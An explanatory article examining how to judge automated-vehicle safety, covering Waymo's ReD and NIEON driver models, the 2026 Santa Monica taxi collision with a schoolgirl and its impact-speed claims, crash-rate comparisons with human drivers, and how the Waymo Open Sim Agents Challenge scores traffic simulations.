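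Waymo also says that ReD can anticipate risks and avoid conflicts altogether. The three tests provide little evidence for this, since each begins with another vehicle causing a conflict. Each test includes only one other vehicle, which never reacts. Schumann and colleagues write that the model would need further work to perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road, or to reason about several people hidden behind obstacles.

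ReD does have practical advantages over NIEON. It doesn't need an analyst to mark when the surprise begins, so a company could run it on thousands of scenarios. Waymo has also released the research code under a non-commercial license, which lets academics check the results.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was traveling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

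Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the taxi braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't name the model or give the response time it used. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the claim is based on something like NIEON.

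If he is right, NIEON's braking formula shows roughly how sensitive the 14 mph is to the assumed response time. Under the formula, a car slows from 17 mph to 14 mph in 2.1 meters and to 6 mph in 4.1 meters. If the taxi and the simulated human braked in the same way, the taxi only had to start braking 2 meters earlier, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the human had responded a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later would have made it about 16 mph.

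The approach speed matters even more. NIEON takes it from the automated car, so the simulated human would also have been driving at 17 mph past a line of cars at school drop-off. The table shows what happens if the human approaches more slowly but has the same response time. Since Waymo didn't publish that time, the table gives results for two possible values. In each column, the distance at which the girl appears is set so that a driver at 17 mph hits her at 14 mph, as in Waymo's claim.

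| Speed before the girl appears | Impact speed with a response time of 0.6 seconds | Impact speed with a response time of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | 7 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.0 meter short | Stops 1.9 meters short |

The taxi was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the scene. But according to the NTSB, the crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

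The taxi itself would probably have stopped in time if it had been traveling at 15 mph. At a given braking force, each meter of braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph took off 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This assumes that the girl appeared when the taxi was in the same place, but a slower taxi would have been further back and had more room.

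In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman mainly objects that such models leave out the caution a driver should show before a child becomes visible. A careful driver would expect children to emerge from between cars at school drop-off and would already have adjusted. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that this driver might even have taken another route, and that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release the video so people could see what the child was doing before emerging.

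Waymo can fairly reply that its claim was about a driver in the same situation, and that braking to under 6 mph did reduce the harm. The kinetic energy at 14 mph is more than five times that at 6. But the company presented the difference as evidence of the "material safety benefit" of its software, and quick braking alone doesn't establish that. If the software approached faster than a careful person would have, its faster braking may only have made up for part of the danger added by its speed.

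The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the taxi exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on January 28, also says that investigators expect to examine how the software behaves around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and did not assess the 14 mph claim in its preliminary account. A Reuters report of November 9, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's investigation but no outcome.

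An impact penalty for this collision would depend on the baseline. If the baseline is inaction, there is no taxi on the street and the girl presumably gets across unhurt, so the penalty covers her whole injury. If it is an attentive human who takes over when she appears, the taxi made things better. If it is a careful human who has been driving since the corner, the taxi probably made things worse. Better predictions of braking wouldn't settle which baseline to use.

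### Ordinary drivers as the baseline

Crash statistics provide another kind of baseline, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. To make the comparison fairer, the institute counted only Waymo crashes that police would normally respond to.

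The reduction in crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, although differences in which crashes get reported to police may explain some of the variation. These figures are much stronger evidence about overall safety than 16 simulated conflicts, because they come from real traffic and include the effects of caution as well as reflexes. But they can't show whether an ordinary driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica.

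An ordinary driver is the right baseline for predicting what happens if automated cars replace human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who argue that society would benefit from introducing cars that are only slightly safer than people instead of waiting for much safer ones. An ideal driver is a more useful baseline for finding out what the cars still do badly. An automated car could crash far less often than ordinary drivers, mainly because some of those drivers are drunk, and still respond worse to a child in the road than any sober person would.

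Removing one human fault from the data doesn't produce an ideal driver either. Scanlon and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Flannagan and colleagues, which found that drivers who weren't using their phones were more likely to be doing something else distracting. A baseline that subtracts phone-related crashes would therefore be too safe, because some drivers would have been eating or adjusting the radio if they hadn't been on their phones.

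Even the ordinary baseline assumes that somebody would have driven the same trip. Without Waymo, some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's taxis spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, and a comparison of crashes per mile doesn't count those extra miles against Waymo. Measuring the company's whole impact would require a model of how people choose to travel as well as one of how they drive.

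### Traffic learned from recordings

NIEON and ReD each model one driver, but a city street has dozens of people who react to one another. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests models that simulate all of them. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds in closed loop, at ten steps per second. It produces 32 of these simulations for every scene.

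The recording shows only one of the ways the scene could have continued, so the scoring doesn't require an exact match. For each of several measurements, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and driving off the road, it uses the 32 rollouts to estimate the probability the model assigned to the recorded value. It then combines the results into a realism score between 0 and 1. In the 2025 round, the best entries scored just under 0.79.

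The score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't mean they were 79 percent realistic, and its distance from 1 doesn't measure how much they still get wrong. A perfect score would only be possible if people were entirely predictable. Suppose drivers at a junction go slowly half the time and fast the other half. A model that reproduces this perfectly gives each recorded speed a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on that measurement.

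An average over everyday scenes also reveals little about emergencies. If drivers swerve violently in one scene out of 10,000, missing every swerve barely lowers a model's average score. Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a leading learned model, in the oncoming-car situation and found that it didn't match people well. They suspect that its training data contained too few dangerous situations and that its training objective was too simple. ReD, which uses hand-written goals, did better, but the researchers had tuned it on that same situation. In the driving study by Choudhury and colleagues, a model with hand-written goals also did better than a learned one on drivers who weren't in the training data.

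Learned models of traffic could still correct a weakness in the crash reconstructions. In Chandler, the other driver followed the same path whatever the replacement did, but a real driver might have braked on seeing a car slow down early. A learned model could simulate that reaction if its training data included enough close calls. Schumann and colleagues suggest using a learned model to generate the possible paths of other vehicles, while ReD still determines when and how to respond.
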